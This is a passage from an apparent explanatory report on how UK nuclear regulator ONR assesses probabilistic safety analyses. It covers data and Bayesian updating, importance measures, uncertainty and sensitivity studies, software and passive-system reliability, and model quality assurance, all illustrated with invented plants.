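The model should also have no artificial asymmetry. For example, if a reactor has two identical cooling loops, an analyst might save time by assuming that the pipe always breaks in loop A. This hardly changes the total calculated risk, but it makes the pump in loop B look more important than the one in loop A, because in the model loop B always has to do the cooling. An operator who used the results to plan maintenance would then underestimate the risk of taking loop A's pump out of service.

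### Where the numbers come from

Once the model is complete, analysts need a frequency or probability for everything in it. ONR ranks the possible sources of data, with the best first:

1. the site itself
2. other stations of the same type
3. the nuclear industry in general
4. other industries, such as oil and gas
5. the manufacturer

The order reflects how closely the conditions resemble those at the plant. A manufacturer may have tested a new valve in a clean workshop, while the one in the plant is twenty years old and sits in a hot room. Analysts should also check that each component covers the same parts in the data as in the model. If the failure rate for a diesel generator in an industry database already includes its starting battery, modelling the battery separately will count it twice. If the rate excludes the battery and the model has no separate battery, the analysis will leave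 out battery failures.

Data from the site are the most relevant, but there are rarely enough of them. The solution that ONR regards as good practice is to combine them with wider data, for example by Bayesian updating. In a simple version, analysts express the general experience as an equivalent number of failures and attempts to start, then add the plant's own:

updated probability = (general failures + plant failures) ÷ (general attempts + plant attempts)

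Suppose the analysts give the industry figure of 0.02 the weight of 2 failures in 100 attempts. The plant tests each of its two diesels every month for five years, for a total of 120 attempts.

| Failures at the plant | From plant data alone | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

With no failures, an estimate from the plant's own data alone would imply that the diesels never fail, which is not credible. With six failures, the updated estimate is nearly double the industry figure, and the chance that both diesels fail independently more than triples. The analysts must judge how much weight to give the general data. If they had treated it as 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, six failures at the plant would have raised the estimate only to 0.023. An inspector therefore needs to ask how they chose the weight, especially if the plant's own record is poor.

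Where no relevant data exist, analysts may use expert judgement if they explain its basis and test how much it affects the results. ONR tells inspectors to closely examine judgements made without a systematic process.

### Older plants and early designs

Few PSAs meet all of these expectations, and ONR does not require them to. It asks for a full-scope PSA from complex new facilities. The owner of an existing plant may produce a narrower or less detailed one if it can argue that the extra work would be out of proportion to the benefit. Inspectors consider the hazard, the complexity of the plant, its remaining life and the rest of the safety case.

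This is sensible for a reactor that will close in three years, where the money might be better spent on a pump. But the argument can become circular, because an owner who wants to leave shutdown out of the PSA has to show that shutdown adds little risk, and cannot be sure of this without analysing it. The problem is greatest at older plants, whose designers had no PSA to help them find weaknesses. A rough estimate often solves the problem, since it costs much less than a full model and can show whether a full model is worth building.

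When a new reactor is being designed, much of the information a PSA needs does not exist yet. There may be no site, written procedures or operators to interview. During generic design assessment (GDA), ONR expects a PSA in proportion to the design information available, but good enough to influence the design while changes are still cheap. Its expectations rise as the project moves to licensing and then to operation.

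In the meantime the analysts must rely on assumptions, for example about how often operators will test a pump. ONR expects the vendor to list and justify these assumptions, to state the date of the design that the PSA describes, and to have a process for replacing each assumption when the facts become available. It does not accept an assumption in place of information that the vendor already has or could obtain.

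## Finding weak points that deterministic analysis misses

In FA.1, its first principle on fault analysis, ONR asks for "suitable and sufficient" design basis analysis (DBA), PSA and severe accident analysis, which together demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In FA.14, it asks the dutyholder to use the PSA to inform the design and help keep the site safe in operation, so only comparing the total risk with the numerical targets is not enough.

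### What each analysis can miss

Design basis analysis mostly takes one fault at a time, with cautious assumptions about the rest of the plant. Analysts use it only for faults that have significant consequences and fall within a set range of frequencies. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), explains that a wider range could make the constraints on building and running the plant unduly onerous. Designers use the results to set the points at which safety systems trip and the limits operators must stay within.

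A plant with three identical diesel generators can pass design basis analysis (DBA) assuming one has failed and another is under repair, even though a single batch of bad fuel could stop all three. DBA assesses each fault separately, so dozens of faults can each pass and still add up to a large risk. It also gives no credit for equipment without a safety classification, so it would not show that the risk is low only because of an unclassified pump.

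PSA analysts add up the faults and include multiple failures and ordinary equipment, but they rely on estimated probabilities. If the illustrative plant's diesels fail one time in five, not the estimated one in fifty, the calculated risk will be far too low, but a DBA showing that the plant survives the loss of a diesel would still hold. PSA analysts also sometimes reuse the DBA's calculations of how the plant behaves after a fault, so an error there would affect both analyses. ONR adds that PSAs do not usually cover sabotage or terrorism.

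Each analysis can also correct the other. Suppose designers assume that a fault happens once in 2,000 years. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), sets the basic safety level (BSL) for such a fault at an off-site dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv). If the PSA analysts find that the fault happens once in 500 years, the level falls to 1 mSv, and the designers may have to improve the safety measures. Inspectors also expect a clear relation between the fault sequences in the two analyses. If an important sequence in the PSA has no counterpart in the DBA, the dutyholder should be able to explain why.

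### Importance measures

The total risk does not tell an owner what to fix. For that, analysts calculate importance measures, which show how much the total depends on each basic event, the smallest item in a fault tree. ONR describes these in TAG-116:

- Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from combinations of failures containing the event.
- The risk increase factor is how many times higher the total would be if the event were certain.
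- The risk decrease factor is how many times lower the total would be if the event never happened.
- Sensitivity measures give the total if the event were ten times more likely, or ten times less.

At the illustrative plant, loss of the grid damages the fuel 7 times in 10 million years and pipe breaks damage it 30 times, a total of 37. This example leaves out the shared battery and shutdown, and assumes that neither the diesels nor the backup cooling would help after a pipe break.

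| Event | Probability | Fussell–Vesely importance | Risk increase factor | Total if ten times more likely (in 10 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel fails independently | 0.02 | 5% | 3.6 | 55 |
| Common cause disables both diesels | 0.001 | 14% | 136 | 82 |
| Backup cooling fails | 0.01 | 19% | 20 | 100 |

Of these events, failure of the backup cooling is the one whose reduction would lower the risk most, because it appears in every combination that starts with loss of the grid. The common cause has the highest risk increase factor. It adds less to the risk than the backup cooling only because it is so rare, so the owner should take great care to keep it rare, for example by not letting the same technician service both diesels on the same day. An owner who looked only at Fussell–Vesely importance could miss the need for this care.

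The risk decrease factor gives the same information as Fussell–Vesely importance in a different form, so it rarely adds anything. The percentages cannot be added together, because a combination of several events counts towards the percentage for each one. The measures also apply to individual events, so analysts need an extra step to rank whole systems. A system with fifty parts, each contributing 1%, may matter more than any of the top-ranked events.

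### How caution can hide the real risk

A cautious estimate can distort importance measures as much as an optimistic one. ONR warns that conservative estimates "may mask the items that are really contributing to total risk". At another invented plant, pump failures, fires and earthquakes damage the fuel 4, 3 and 3 times in 10 million years respectively, or once in a million years altogether. Because the analysts are unsure about earthquakes, they overstate their contribution tenfold. This makes pump failures appear to contribute about 11% of the total risk instead of 40%.

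| Cause of fuel damage | Realistic frequency (in 10 million a year) | Realistic share | Frequency in the PSA | Share in the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failures | 4 | 40% | 4 | 11% |
| Fires | 3 | 30% | 3 | 8% |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 30% | 30 | 81% |
| Total | 10 | 100% | 37 | 100% |

Halving the pump failures would really remove 20% of the risk, but the PSA shows a reduction of about 5%. The change prevents 2 accidents in 10 million years either way, so a careful cost-benefit calculation would value it correctly, but an owner who ranks projects by percentage would probably drop it. Strengthening the building against earthquakes would look ten times more valuable than it is.

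Overstating a risk can make a harmful change look safe. Suppose a PSA estimates 30 accidents from earthquakes in 10 million years, when a realistic estimate is 3. A modification would cut the earthquake risk by a third but add 3 accidents from pump failures over the same period. The PSA would show 10 fewer accidents from earthquakes and 3 more from pump failures, a net reduction of 7. Realistically, the modification would prevent only 1 accident from earthquakes, so the plant would become more dangerous. This is why ONR says that avoiding conservatism is particularly important when a dutyholder uses PSA to evaluate a trade-off.

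### The one-tenth test

A designer can use the PSA to check whether the design is balanced. The IAEA requires that no feature or initiating fault contribute disproportionately to the risk. The requirement, as ONR quotes it, includes no figure, but ONR provides one and uses it in two ways.

In its text on FA.10, the principle on the need for PSA, ONR compares the risk from each class of accident, such as electrical faults, with the total risk. It gives "of the order of one tenth or greater" as an example of a disproportionate share, but says in TAG-116 that this is not a requirement. It could hardly be one, because a facility typically has about ten classes of accident, and unless all ten contribute equally, at least one must exceed a tenth. A dutyholder could also bring a class below a tenth by splitting it in two. The figure is more useful as a prompt. Inspectors look at the largest classes,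 ask whether the dutyholder could practicably reduce them, and ask it to justify a design that seems unbalanced.

The text on Target 8, which limits the frequency of accidents that could give someone off the site a dose, compares each class with a tenth of the target's BSL for each dose band. For accidents above 1,000 mSv, the BSL is 100 in a million a year, so a class would stand out at 10 in a million. These two plants are invented:

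| Plant | All accidents above 1,000 mSv (in a million a year) | Largest class (in a million a year) | Share of the plant's total | Share of the BSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Old | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |

The new plant is less balanced than the old one, but its largest class is more than thirty times rarer. ONR says comparison with the BSL matters most for older facilities, and that a class above a tenth of the BSL could indicate poorly controlled risk. If a plant's total is below the BSL, any class that exceeds a tenth of the BSL must also exceed a tenth of the total. Comparing classes with the BSL therefore identifies the imbalances that deserve attention first.

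In the 2026 draft, ONR keeps the comparison with total risk but asks only that the dutyholder identify, understand and justify any class that contributes a tenth or more of it. The text on Risk Indicator 8, which replaces Target 8, no longer includes the one-tenth threshold.

### Cranes, safety classes and maintenance

In an appendix to TAG-116, ONR describes how a dutyholder used PSA to find a weak point. A facility near the end of its life was changing the way it operated, which put more demands on its fuel-handling cranes. The analysts adapted the PSA to the new way of working and found that some of the cranes posed a relatively high risk. The dutyholder compared this risk with the time and cost of improvements, concluded that it was not ALARP, and proposed changes to the cranes. It could argue that the risk was ALARP only after making those changes. ONR gives no figures, so we can't tell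 how much the changes reduced the risk.

Analysts can also use PSA to check whether equipment has the right safety class. Engineers assign classes mainly by deterministic rules, and a higher class brings higher standards of installation, testing and maintenance. If the PSA shows that an unclassified system contributes a lot to the risk, ONR expects the dutyholder to review whether a higher class would help. If a Class 1 system appears to matter little, inspectors may ask whether the dutyholder is spending its effort in the right place. Analysts can check by recalculating the risk with the system ten times more reliable, ten times less reliable, or unavailable. The calculation with the system unavailable is the most important before anyone lowers a class. A system may contribute little to the risk because Class 1 standards have made it reliable, and the calculated risk will then rise sharply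 without it.

Operators use PSA day to day through a risk monitor, a version of the model that calculates the risk for the equipment available at that moment. If one of the illustrative plant's diesels is out for repair, the risk from loss of the grid rises from 7 to 105 in 10 million a year. These peaks don't show in the annual average. Planners can avoid scheduling the repair in a stormy week, when the grid is more likely to fail, or while the backup cooling is also out of service. Heysham 2, Torness and Sizewell B all use risk monitors.

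A PSA can also help an owner decide how often to test equipment, but the simplest models can mislead. Most analysts multiply a component's failure rate by the time since its last test. By this method, a pump tested every three months instead of every month is three times as likely, on average, to have failed unnoticed. If some failures come from the strain of starting rather than from standing idle, the true increase is smaller. ONR also tells inspectors to look at all proposed changes together and warns against "salami-slicing". Ten changes that each add 3% to the risk may each look harmless, but together they add about 30%.

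### How ONR uses the models itself

ONR holds copies of the PSA models for all civil reactors operating or under construction in the UK. When a dutyholder reports an incident, ONR's specialists can use the model to calculate how close the plant came to an accident. They call the incident highly significant if the probability of core damage, given what happened, was above 1 in 10,000, and moderately significant if it was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The thresholds are ten times lower for the probability of a release that would give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv.

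If the illustrative plant lost the grid with everything else working, the probability of fuel damage would be:

(0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001) × 0.01 = 1.4 in 100,000

That is a moderately significant incident. If one diesel had been out for repair at the time, the probability would have been about 21 in 100,000, making the incident highly significant. In both cases nobody is hurt and the reactor shuts down safely, so without the model they could look much the same.

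One facility's grid supplies failed several times, causing unplanned shutdowns and some equipment failures. Its PSA used the normal frequency of grid loss for that type of facility. The specialists raised the frequency to match what had happened, found a highly significant increase in risk, and passed the result to the inspectors dealing with the dutyholder. Inspectors also use the PSA models to choose what to look at on a site visit. The PSA team produces a one-page summary for each reactor, listing the initiating faults, common causes, operator actions and fault sequences that matter most.

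### Why a low figure is not enough

ONR does not accept a low PSA result, even one below the basic safety objective (BSO), as proof that the risk is ALARP. The legal question is whether the dutyholder could reasonably do more, which depends on the size of the risk, what further measures exist and what they would cost. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), better known to inspectors as TAG-004, states that appearing to meet the numerical criteria is "not sufficient on its own" to show that a plant is safe enough.

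When a dutyholder chooses between improvements, the one with the largest effect in the PSA may not be the best. Suppose a plant has ten years left to run. Option A would cut the chance of an accident by 3 in 10 million per year but take six years to install, while option B would cut it by 2 in 10 million per year and take one year to install. Over the plant's remaining life, A would reduce the chance of an accident by 12 in 10 million (3 × 4 years) and B by 18 in 10 million (2 × 9 years). An option may also depend on untested technology or be difficult to operate.

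ONR also rejects arguments that rely on artificial limits in the model. Analysts often cap the reliability they claim for a control system because its safety class does not support a stronger claim. For example, they might calculate a failure probability of 5 in 100,000 but enter 10 in 100,000. An extra sensor would halve the calculated figure but leave the PSA figure unchanged, so the owner could say that the sensor brings no benefit. That argument would be circular, because the cap reflects doubt about the system and the sensor might reduce that doubt. The same applies if analysts assume a minimum failure probability for any group of pumps to allow for common causes, and the owner then uses that minimum as a reason not to install a different type of pump.

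### Could risk figures replace some engineering rules?

There is a good case for giving the figures more weight. Under the single failure rule in DBA, a valve that sticks once in a million attempts counts the same as a diesel that fails one time in fifty. Following such rules can be very expensive. At the illustrative plant, they might lead the owner to install a third diesel, at an invented cost of £30 million, which would prevent about 2 accidents in 10 million years. If the accident would cost £5 billion and the plant will run for 40 years, the diesel is worth:

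2 in 10 million a year × 40 years × £5 billion = £40,000

Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law does not seem to require spending more than £400,000. The owner could probably save more lives by spending the £30 million on something else, perhaps at another plant. The rules also already depend on frequencies, since DBA leaves out the rarest faults. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* proposes that "one line of justification should be enough" for a risk low enough to be intrinsically ALARP.

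The calculation for the third diesel assumes that the backup cooling fails only one time in a hundred. If the analysts overlooked a cable that the backup cooling shares with the grid connection, so that the cooling always fails when the grid does, the third diesel would prevent a hundred times more accidents and be worth £4 million. A factor of 10 would then justify spending £40 million, and the owner should install it. The single failure rule protects the plant whether or not anyone knows about the cable. The rules also help to produce the low figures, because the diesels' failure probability would rise above 0.02 if the owner stopped maintaining them to the standard that their safety class requires.

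This reply is convincing for a reactor, where a hundredfold error could mean a serious accident. It is much weaker for a small store of low-activity waste, where a risk a hundred times larger than the estimate might still be small. ONR largely accepts this. It does not expect such facilities to have a PSA, and its inspectors need not seek improvements below the BSO. But somebody still has to show that the risk is below that threshold. A short, deliberately pessimistic calculation may be enough for a simple store, and one line could then refer to it, but a reactor needs a full PSA to produce the estimate. Also, no level of risk is automatically ALARP in law.

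ONR leaves some room for arguments from risk. In TAG-004, it says that a probabilistic case for departing from good practice is easier to accept if deterministic analysis also shows that the alternative is safer. The 2026 draft goes a little further. It would let dutyholders use less cautious assumptions, down to best estimates where appropriate, in DBA for faults and sequences rarer than about once in 100,000 years. It would also let them define the design basis for natural hazards from the risk framework, if they can justify it. But it would extend DBA for high-consequence faults to common cause failures and sequences with several failures, which are among the weak points that analysts have needed a PSA to find.

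## How inspectors treat uncertainty and sensitivity

The illustrative plant's analysts calculated that loss of the grid would damage the fuel 7 times in 10 million years. They could be wrong in three ways:

- **Parameter uncertainty.** They may have used the wrong numbers. The backup cooling might fail one time in forty, not one in a hundred.
- **Modelling uncertainty.** They may have represented the plant wrongly, for example by assuming that one diesel generator is enough when the plant needs both.
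- **Completeness uncertainty.** They may have left something out, such as a hazard that nobody thought of.

The standard way to analyse parameter uncertainty is to sample the input values. Analysts can explore modelling uncertainty by changing the model and recalculating. No calculation can measure completeness uncertainty, so inspectors rely on the checks of scope and screening described earlier.

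### Sampling the input values

In its checklist for power reactors, ONR expects every frequency and probability in a PSA to have a mean and a distribution. Analysts often choose a lognormal distribution and describe its width by an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that the true value is more than ten times the median and an equal chance that it is less than a tenth of the median.

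The PSA software then combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation:

1. It draws a value at random for each input.
2. It calculates the total frequency from those values.
3. It repeats this thousands of times with new values.
4. It reports the mean of all the totals and the range that most of them fall in.

The illustrative plant's largest sequence is a loss of the grid, followed by a common cause that disables both diesels and a failure of the backup cooling. If the analysts give these inputs error factors of 3, 10 and 3, the results are:

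| Input | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the grid | 0.05 a year | 0.12 a year |
| Common cause disables both diesels | 0.001 | 0.0038 |
| Backup cooling fails | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| Whole sequence | 5 in 10 million a year | 19 in 10 million a year |

Multiplying the three upper values would give about 110 in 10 million, nearly six times the sequence's 95th percentile, because all three inputs are unlikely to be that high at once. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide from a group of senior nuclear executives called the Safety Directors' Forum, warns analysts that excessive conservatisms multiply in this way.

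The calculated range depends on the error factors, so inspectors check whether the analysts assigned them systematically and can justify them. If an analyst gives every component an error factor of 3 out of habit, no evidence supports the width of the resulting distribution. Evidence is scarcest for rare hazards. Macleod and Thompson (2015), who were both ONR inspectors, attribute the significant uncertainty in hazard analysis to limited data and little operating experience of rare events in *Limitations and Uncertainties in the Analysis of Major External and Internal Hazards*.

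### Why the mean matters

Suppose that analysts estimate the frequency of an accident that would give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts. Their distribution is lognormal, with a median of 1 in a million a year and a 95th percentile of 10 in a million. The median equals the basic safety objective (BSO) in Target 8. But the mean is higher, because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it:

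mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 in a million, well above the objective. The gap grows quickly as the analysts become less certain:

| Error factor | Median (in a million a year) | Mean (in a million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 8.5 |

The mean determines how many accidents to expect. If a hundred plants had true frequencies spread like the middle row, half would be below 1 in a million, but the five worst would cause about 40% of the accidents and the group average would be 2.7 in a million. A cost-benefit calculation also needs the mean, because the expected loss is the mean frequency multiplied by the cost of the accident.

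ONR expects dutyholders to compare the mean from the sampling with its targets. Analysts could get a figure more easily by putting the mean of each input into the model and calculating once, but this can be too low. Suppose they think that the diesels' failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The average is 0.02, so the simple calculation gives 0.0004 for both diesels failing independently. But the diesels are identical, so whichever value is right applies to both:

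(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.0005

The software has to use the same sampled value for both diesels, or the result will omit this difference. In this example the error is 25%, and it grows with the uncertainty and with the number of identical machines.

### What the sampling leaves out

ONR warns in TAG-116 that the uncertainty calculated in this way is only one contribution to the total. It lists several sources of modelling uncertainty:

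- how the analysts grouped the initiating faults
- which accident scenarios they chose for the supporting calculations
- how well they understand the physical processes
- how they modelled human actions and software
- how they treated equipment in conditions it was not qualified for
- which probabilistic methods they used

The illustrative plant's analysts assumed that one diesel could supply everything the plant needs after losing the grid. If the plant needs both, the failure of either one is enough to lose power, and the frequency of fuel damage rises from 7 in 10 million a year to about 200 in 10 million. Monte Carlo sampling would not reveal the effect of this assumption, because every sample uses the same model. The results would cluster around 7 in 10 million however many samples the analysts ran.

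Some probabilities in a Level 2 PSA, which models the containment, describe the analysts' doubt about a physical fact. If they give the containment a 0.1 probability of failing when hydrogen burns inside it, they may mean that they are 90% confident it would always hold, rather than that it would fail in one accident in ten. ONR expects them to distinguish this doubt from random failure and, where appropriate, to set the probability to either 0 or 1 in each sample. At the illustrative plant, 90% of the samples would then give no release at all, and the other 10% would give a release every time the fuel is damaged. The mean would still be 0.7 in 10 million a year, but the range would show that the containment might give no protection against hydrogen.

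Some omissions make a PSA overestimate risk. Most PSAs leave out repairs, for example, because analysts do not know how long repairs would take after an accident. The overestimate is especially large for slow accidents, in which staff would have days to mend a pump.

### Sensitivity studies and principle AV.6

In principle AV.6 of the current SAPs, ONR asks for studies of how much the analysis and its conclusions depend on the assumptions, data and calculation methods. The 2026 ONR draft has a separate chapter on calculation methods and models.

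A sensitivity study changes an assumption and recalculates the result. Analysts cannot vary everything, so they use importance measures to choose the basic events that matter most. They also vary modelling choices, such as how many diesel generators the plant needs. ONR expects the studies to include combinations of assumptions and to cover a wide enough range of conditions to give confidence in the conclusions.

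The reason for testing combinations is clear if the illustrative plant's owner has set itself a limit of 20 in 10 million a year for fuel damage after a loss of the grid:

| What the analysts change | Fuel damage (in 10 million a year) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | Yes |
| Backup cooling twice as likely to fail | 14 | Yes |
| Common cause twice as likely | 12 | Yes |
| Both | 24 | No |

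An owner who tested the assumptions one at a time would conclude that the plant was safely within the limit. But both estimates could easily be wrong together, particularly if the same analysts made them from the same optimistic data.

If a plausible change reverses a conclusion, the inspector does not automatically reject the safety case. ONR expects the dutyholder to take reasonably practicable steps to reduce the uncertainty, such as collecting more data or using an independent method or computer code. Under ONR's guidance on PSA-based decisions, the dutyholder can show that it has minimised the most important uncertainties, show that they do not affect the result, or allow for them by applying the precautionary principle, which means being cautious while the facts are in doubt.

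Changing the plant may be easier than improving the estimate. If the owner in this example replaced one diesel with a different make and halved the common cause probability, the result with both assumptions at their worse values would fall from 24 to 14 in 10 million. The result would then meet the limit whichever estimate was right.

ONR advises inspectors to pay more attention to a study's assumptions and uncertainties if the calculated risk is near or above the basic safety level (BSL).

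### Software: a failure probability nobody can measure

Older British plants have control systems built from relays, simple electrical switches whose failures are well understood. At the advanced gas-cooled reactors, the equipment that starts safety systems in sequence contains hundreds of relays, which analysts modelled explicitly. New plants use digital systems, and owners install them in old plants as the original equipment becomes obsolete.

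Analysts can use tests and operating records to estimate how often a digital system's hardware fails, as they do for a pump. But software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, not wear, and it may work perfectly for years until a particular combination of inputs exposes a mistake. Four identical computers running the same program would then fail together, so designers protect the plant with a second system that works differently.

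According to ONR, analysts have traditionally either ignored software failures, which is optimistic, or used values linked to safety integrity levels, which is conservative. These levels are grades in an international standard, with higher grades requiring greater reliability and more rigorous development. The values are high-confidence figures, meaning that engineers are nearly certain the system is at least that reliable. For a computer-based system important to safety, ONR does not accept a high-confidence claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. A PSA needs a best estimate, which may be better than this limit if the dutyholder can support it. Inspectors should consult control and instrumentation specialists about such claims for systems that matter to the risk.

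#### How many tests would be enough?

The difference between the two kinds of claim is clear from statistical testing, in which engineers run the system through a large number of simulated demands. If it never fails, the number of tests they need is:

tests ≈ ln(1 ÷ (1 − confidence)) ÷ failure probability

| Confidence | Failure-free tests needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% (high confidence) | About 46,000 |
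| 50% (best estimate) | About 7,000 |

A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands would pass 46,000 tests in a row only about 1% of the time. It would pass 7,000 in a row about half the time, so passing 7,000 is much weaker evidence of reliability. If engineers have already run 46,000 failure-free tests for the deterministic case, the same results support a best estimate of about 1.5 failures per 100,000 demands.

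The formula assumes that the tests resemble the demands the system would face in a real accident. If the programmers overlooked an unusual combination of faults, the testers may have overlooked it too. This supports ONR's position that a best estimate should not rest on statistical testing alone. Inspectors also look for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent engineers have examined the software, for instance by analysing its source code.

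#### No established method

ONR commissioned research into how other industries treat software reliability. Parts of the aviation industry set requirements for software during development but leave out software failures when they calculate the final reliability of the aircraft. The railway, car, oil and defence industries, among others, use safety integrity levels or something similar. NASA comes closest to a best estimate by combining experience of similar software with test results. The researchers found no established best-estimate method that could count as relevant good practice.

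ONR still expects dutyholders to include software failures in a PSA. Dutyholders have sometimes persuaded it that a system was more reliable than the high-confidence figure implied, usually by pointing to experience with the same software at other plants. These arguments have typically reduced the estimated failure probability by a factor of ten. Operating experience cannot rule out an undiscovered mistake, but it is evidence that the mistake, if there is one, rarely matters in practice.

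#### The four runs

No single estimate of how often software fails is reliable, so ONR suggests that inspectors consider asking for the PSA results with several. For example, one digital controller might start both diesels and the backup cooling, with a best estimate that its software fails once in 100,000 demands. If the software fails after the grid is lost, neither the diesels nor the backup cooling starts, and the fuel is damaged.

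| Run | Software failure probability | Fuel damage (in 10 million a year) | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 12 | Base case for the PSA, and for risk monitors |
| High confidence | 1 in 10,000 | 57 | Setting reliability requirements |
| Software failures switched off | 0 | 7 | Judging the hardware and its layout |
| Other values, such as | 1 in 1,000 | 507 | Finding where the design depends on the software |

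The total rises more than seventyfold between the third and fourth runs, so the design depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. If the owner gave the backup cooling its own relay-based starting circuit, a software failure could no longer disable everything. With a software failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the total would fall from 507 to about 12 in 10 million. This is worth considering even if the owner does not know the software's true reliability.

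Vendors seeking generic design assessment (GDA) are in a similar position because they rarely have enough evidence to support a best estimate for software still in development. A sensitivity study shows inspectors how much would change if that evidence never became available.

#### Shared software

The analysts must also decide how likely a mistake in one system is to affect another. The simplest assumption is that every software failure disables every system on the same platform. ONR accepts this for low-risk systems or where design details are missing. For a best estimate, it prefers a lower probability if the systems perform their functions differently enough to justify one. Control and instrumentation inspectors may still want to see the analysis run with complete dependence.

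Software can also act when it should not. A faulty controller might open a valve and start an accident, then fail to close the valve because the same mistake affects both commands. Analysts who treated these two failures as independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

### Passive cooling

Passive systems use natural forces instead of pumps. Some, such as control rods that fall into the reactor under gravity, are easy to test, and analysts can estimate their reliability from records. Cooling by natural convection is harder to assess. Hot water rises, cooler water sinks to replace it, and the flow carries heat away from the fuel without any power. But the force driving this flow is much weaker than a pump's, so a partial blockage, a leak or trapped gas could stop it.

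Analysts used to assume that convection always worked, so they left it out of the model. The error was usually small, because convection only mattered after several active systems had failed. But some of the latest reactor designs rely on convection as a main means of cooling after a shutdown. If convection fails once in 1,000 demands, ignoring its failures omits a 1 in 10 million chance of losing cooling per demand when it backs up pumps that fail once in 10,000 demands, but a 1 in 1,000 chance when it is the only cooling system.

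ONR expects analysts to treat passive systems in the same way as active ones, but accepts that the reliability of passive systems is harder to estimate. Evidence of that reliability may come from test rigs or computer simulations, and inspectors should check that it covers the full range of accident conditions in which the system has to work. For example, a simulation that is accurate for a clean pipe at normal pressure may not be accurate for a corroded pipe with gas in it.

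### Decimal places, expert judgement and assumptions

Control and instrumentation engineers usually state reliability to the nearest power of ten, while a PSA may contain a figure such as 3.4 in 100,000. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of the implied accuracy, but not to dismiss the figure or ask analysts to round it if that would change the results. The extra digits can help when comparing designs. If two versions of a controller come out at 3.4 and 2.3 in 100,000, and the uncertain software figure is the same in both, the difference may be a real improvement in the hardware. Rounding both to 1 in 10,000 would hide it. Both figures may still be inaccurate, since an error in the software estimate could be far larger than the difference between them.

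Expert judgement supplies many of the least certain figures. For software failures that matter to the risk, ONR says the dutyholder may need a panel of experts who understand both the system and the consequences of its failure. It expects error factors to reflect how uncertain the judgement is. Combining the evidence into one number can hide a problem. For example, a panel might settle on 1 in 100,000 because an excellent operating record offsets a poorly written specification. The figure may be reasonable, but the law still requires the dutyholder to rewrite the specification if that is reasonably practicable.

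ONR expects the table of assumptions that accompanies a PSA to link each assumption clearly to the parts of the model that depend on it. If the table records that the diesels' failure probability assumes monthly tests, a planner who wants to test them every three months can see which figures must change. In TAG-116, ONR also asks the owner to record the uncertainties in each part of the analysis systematically, so that its staff can judge whether the model is good enough for a particular use.

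### Does the uncertainty make the targets meaningless?

The Lewis group complained that the *Reactor Safety Study* greatly understated its own uncertainty, and a critic could extend that complaint to any comparison with a numerical target. Meeting the target means little if analysts can calculate only part of the uncertainty and the rest might be larger. A calculated range may make matters worse, because readers will assume that the truth lies inside it. At the illustrative plant, overlooking a shared battery made the risk look about 25 times lower than it was, and no error factor would have covered that mistake.

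ONR says in TAG-116 that a PSA often reveals uncertainties that deterministic assumptions would hide. For example, an engineer who shows that a plant survives the loss of one diesel generator also makes assumptions about batteries and software, but does not have to quantify them. Revealing these uncertainties is a good reason to do a PSA, but it does not make the PSA's total risk estimate more accurate.

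The comparison is easier to defend when the calculated frequency is well below the level. If the frequency is a hundredth of the level, and no plausible change to the assumptions raises it more than tenfold, the inspector has learned something useful despite the uncertainty. If it is only 20% below the level, the inspector learns almost nothing from the comparison and should concentrate on the assumptions. ONR does not use the figure as a pass mark in either case.

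The objection remains strongest for plants with very low calculated risks. Suppose that the analysts at an old plant and a new one each overlook accidents with a frequency of 1 in a million a year:

| Plant | Calculated frequency (in a million a year) | True frequency (in a million a year) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 51 | 2% |
| New | 0.1 | 1.1 | Elevenfold |

The same omission hardly affects the old plant's figure but makes the new plant's almost worthless. If the omitted accidents would give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts, counting them would also move the new plant from below the BSO to above it. The omission might therefore lead inspectors to give the new plant less attention than it needs. ONR tells them to consider the scope and limitations of the PSA before they reduce their attention. This helps with known gaps, such as a missing analysis of shutdown,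 but an inspector cannot allow for an accident that nobody has thought of. The best protection against such accidents is engineering, such as a second means of cooling that shares nothing with the first.

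## Quality assurance, peer review and keeping the model current

The illustrative plant's model has only a handful of basic events, but the PSA of a real reactor has thousands and takes many specialists years to produce. Inspectors can't rebuild it to check its results, so they look at how the analysts built it, who else has reviewed it, and whether it still describes the plant.

### From the model back to the plant

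In the current SAPs, ONR asks for documentation that allows others to review the models and data (AV.5) and for a PSA that reflects the current design and operation of the facility (FA.11). ONR interprets this to mean that every part of a PSA should be traceable to a plant document or, where no information exists yet, to a recorded assumption. Without that link, nobody can check the model or correct it when the plant changes.

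An inspector might pick the 0.02 failure probability of the illustrative plant's diesels. The data report should show which tests and failures the figure came from, and the plant's logs should contain them. If the analysts assumed monthly tests, a maintenance procedure should require them. The inspector can also work in the other direction, choosing a valve during a site visit and asking where it is in the model. This can reveal omissions, because a valve that the analysts forgot has no entry to trace back.

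Software can make it easier to maintain the link between the model and the plant's design. ONR says the analysts for Hinkley Point C used a semi-automated tool called KB3 to build detailed fault trees from the station's piping and instrumentation diagrams. An error in a diagram would still end up in the model.

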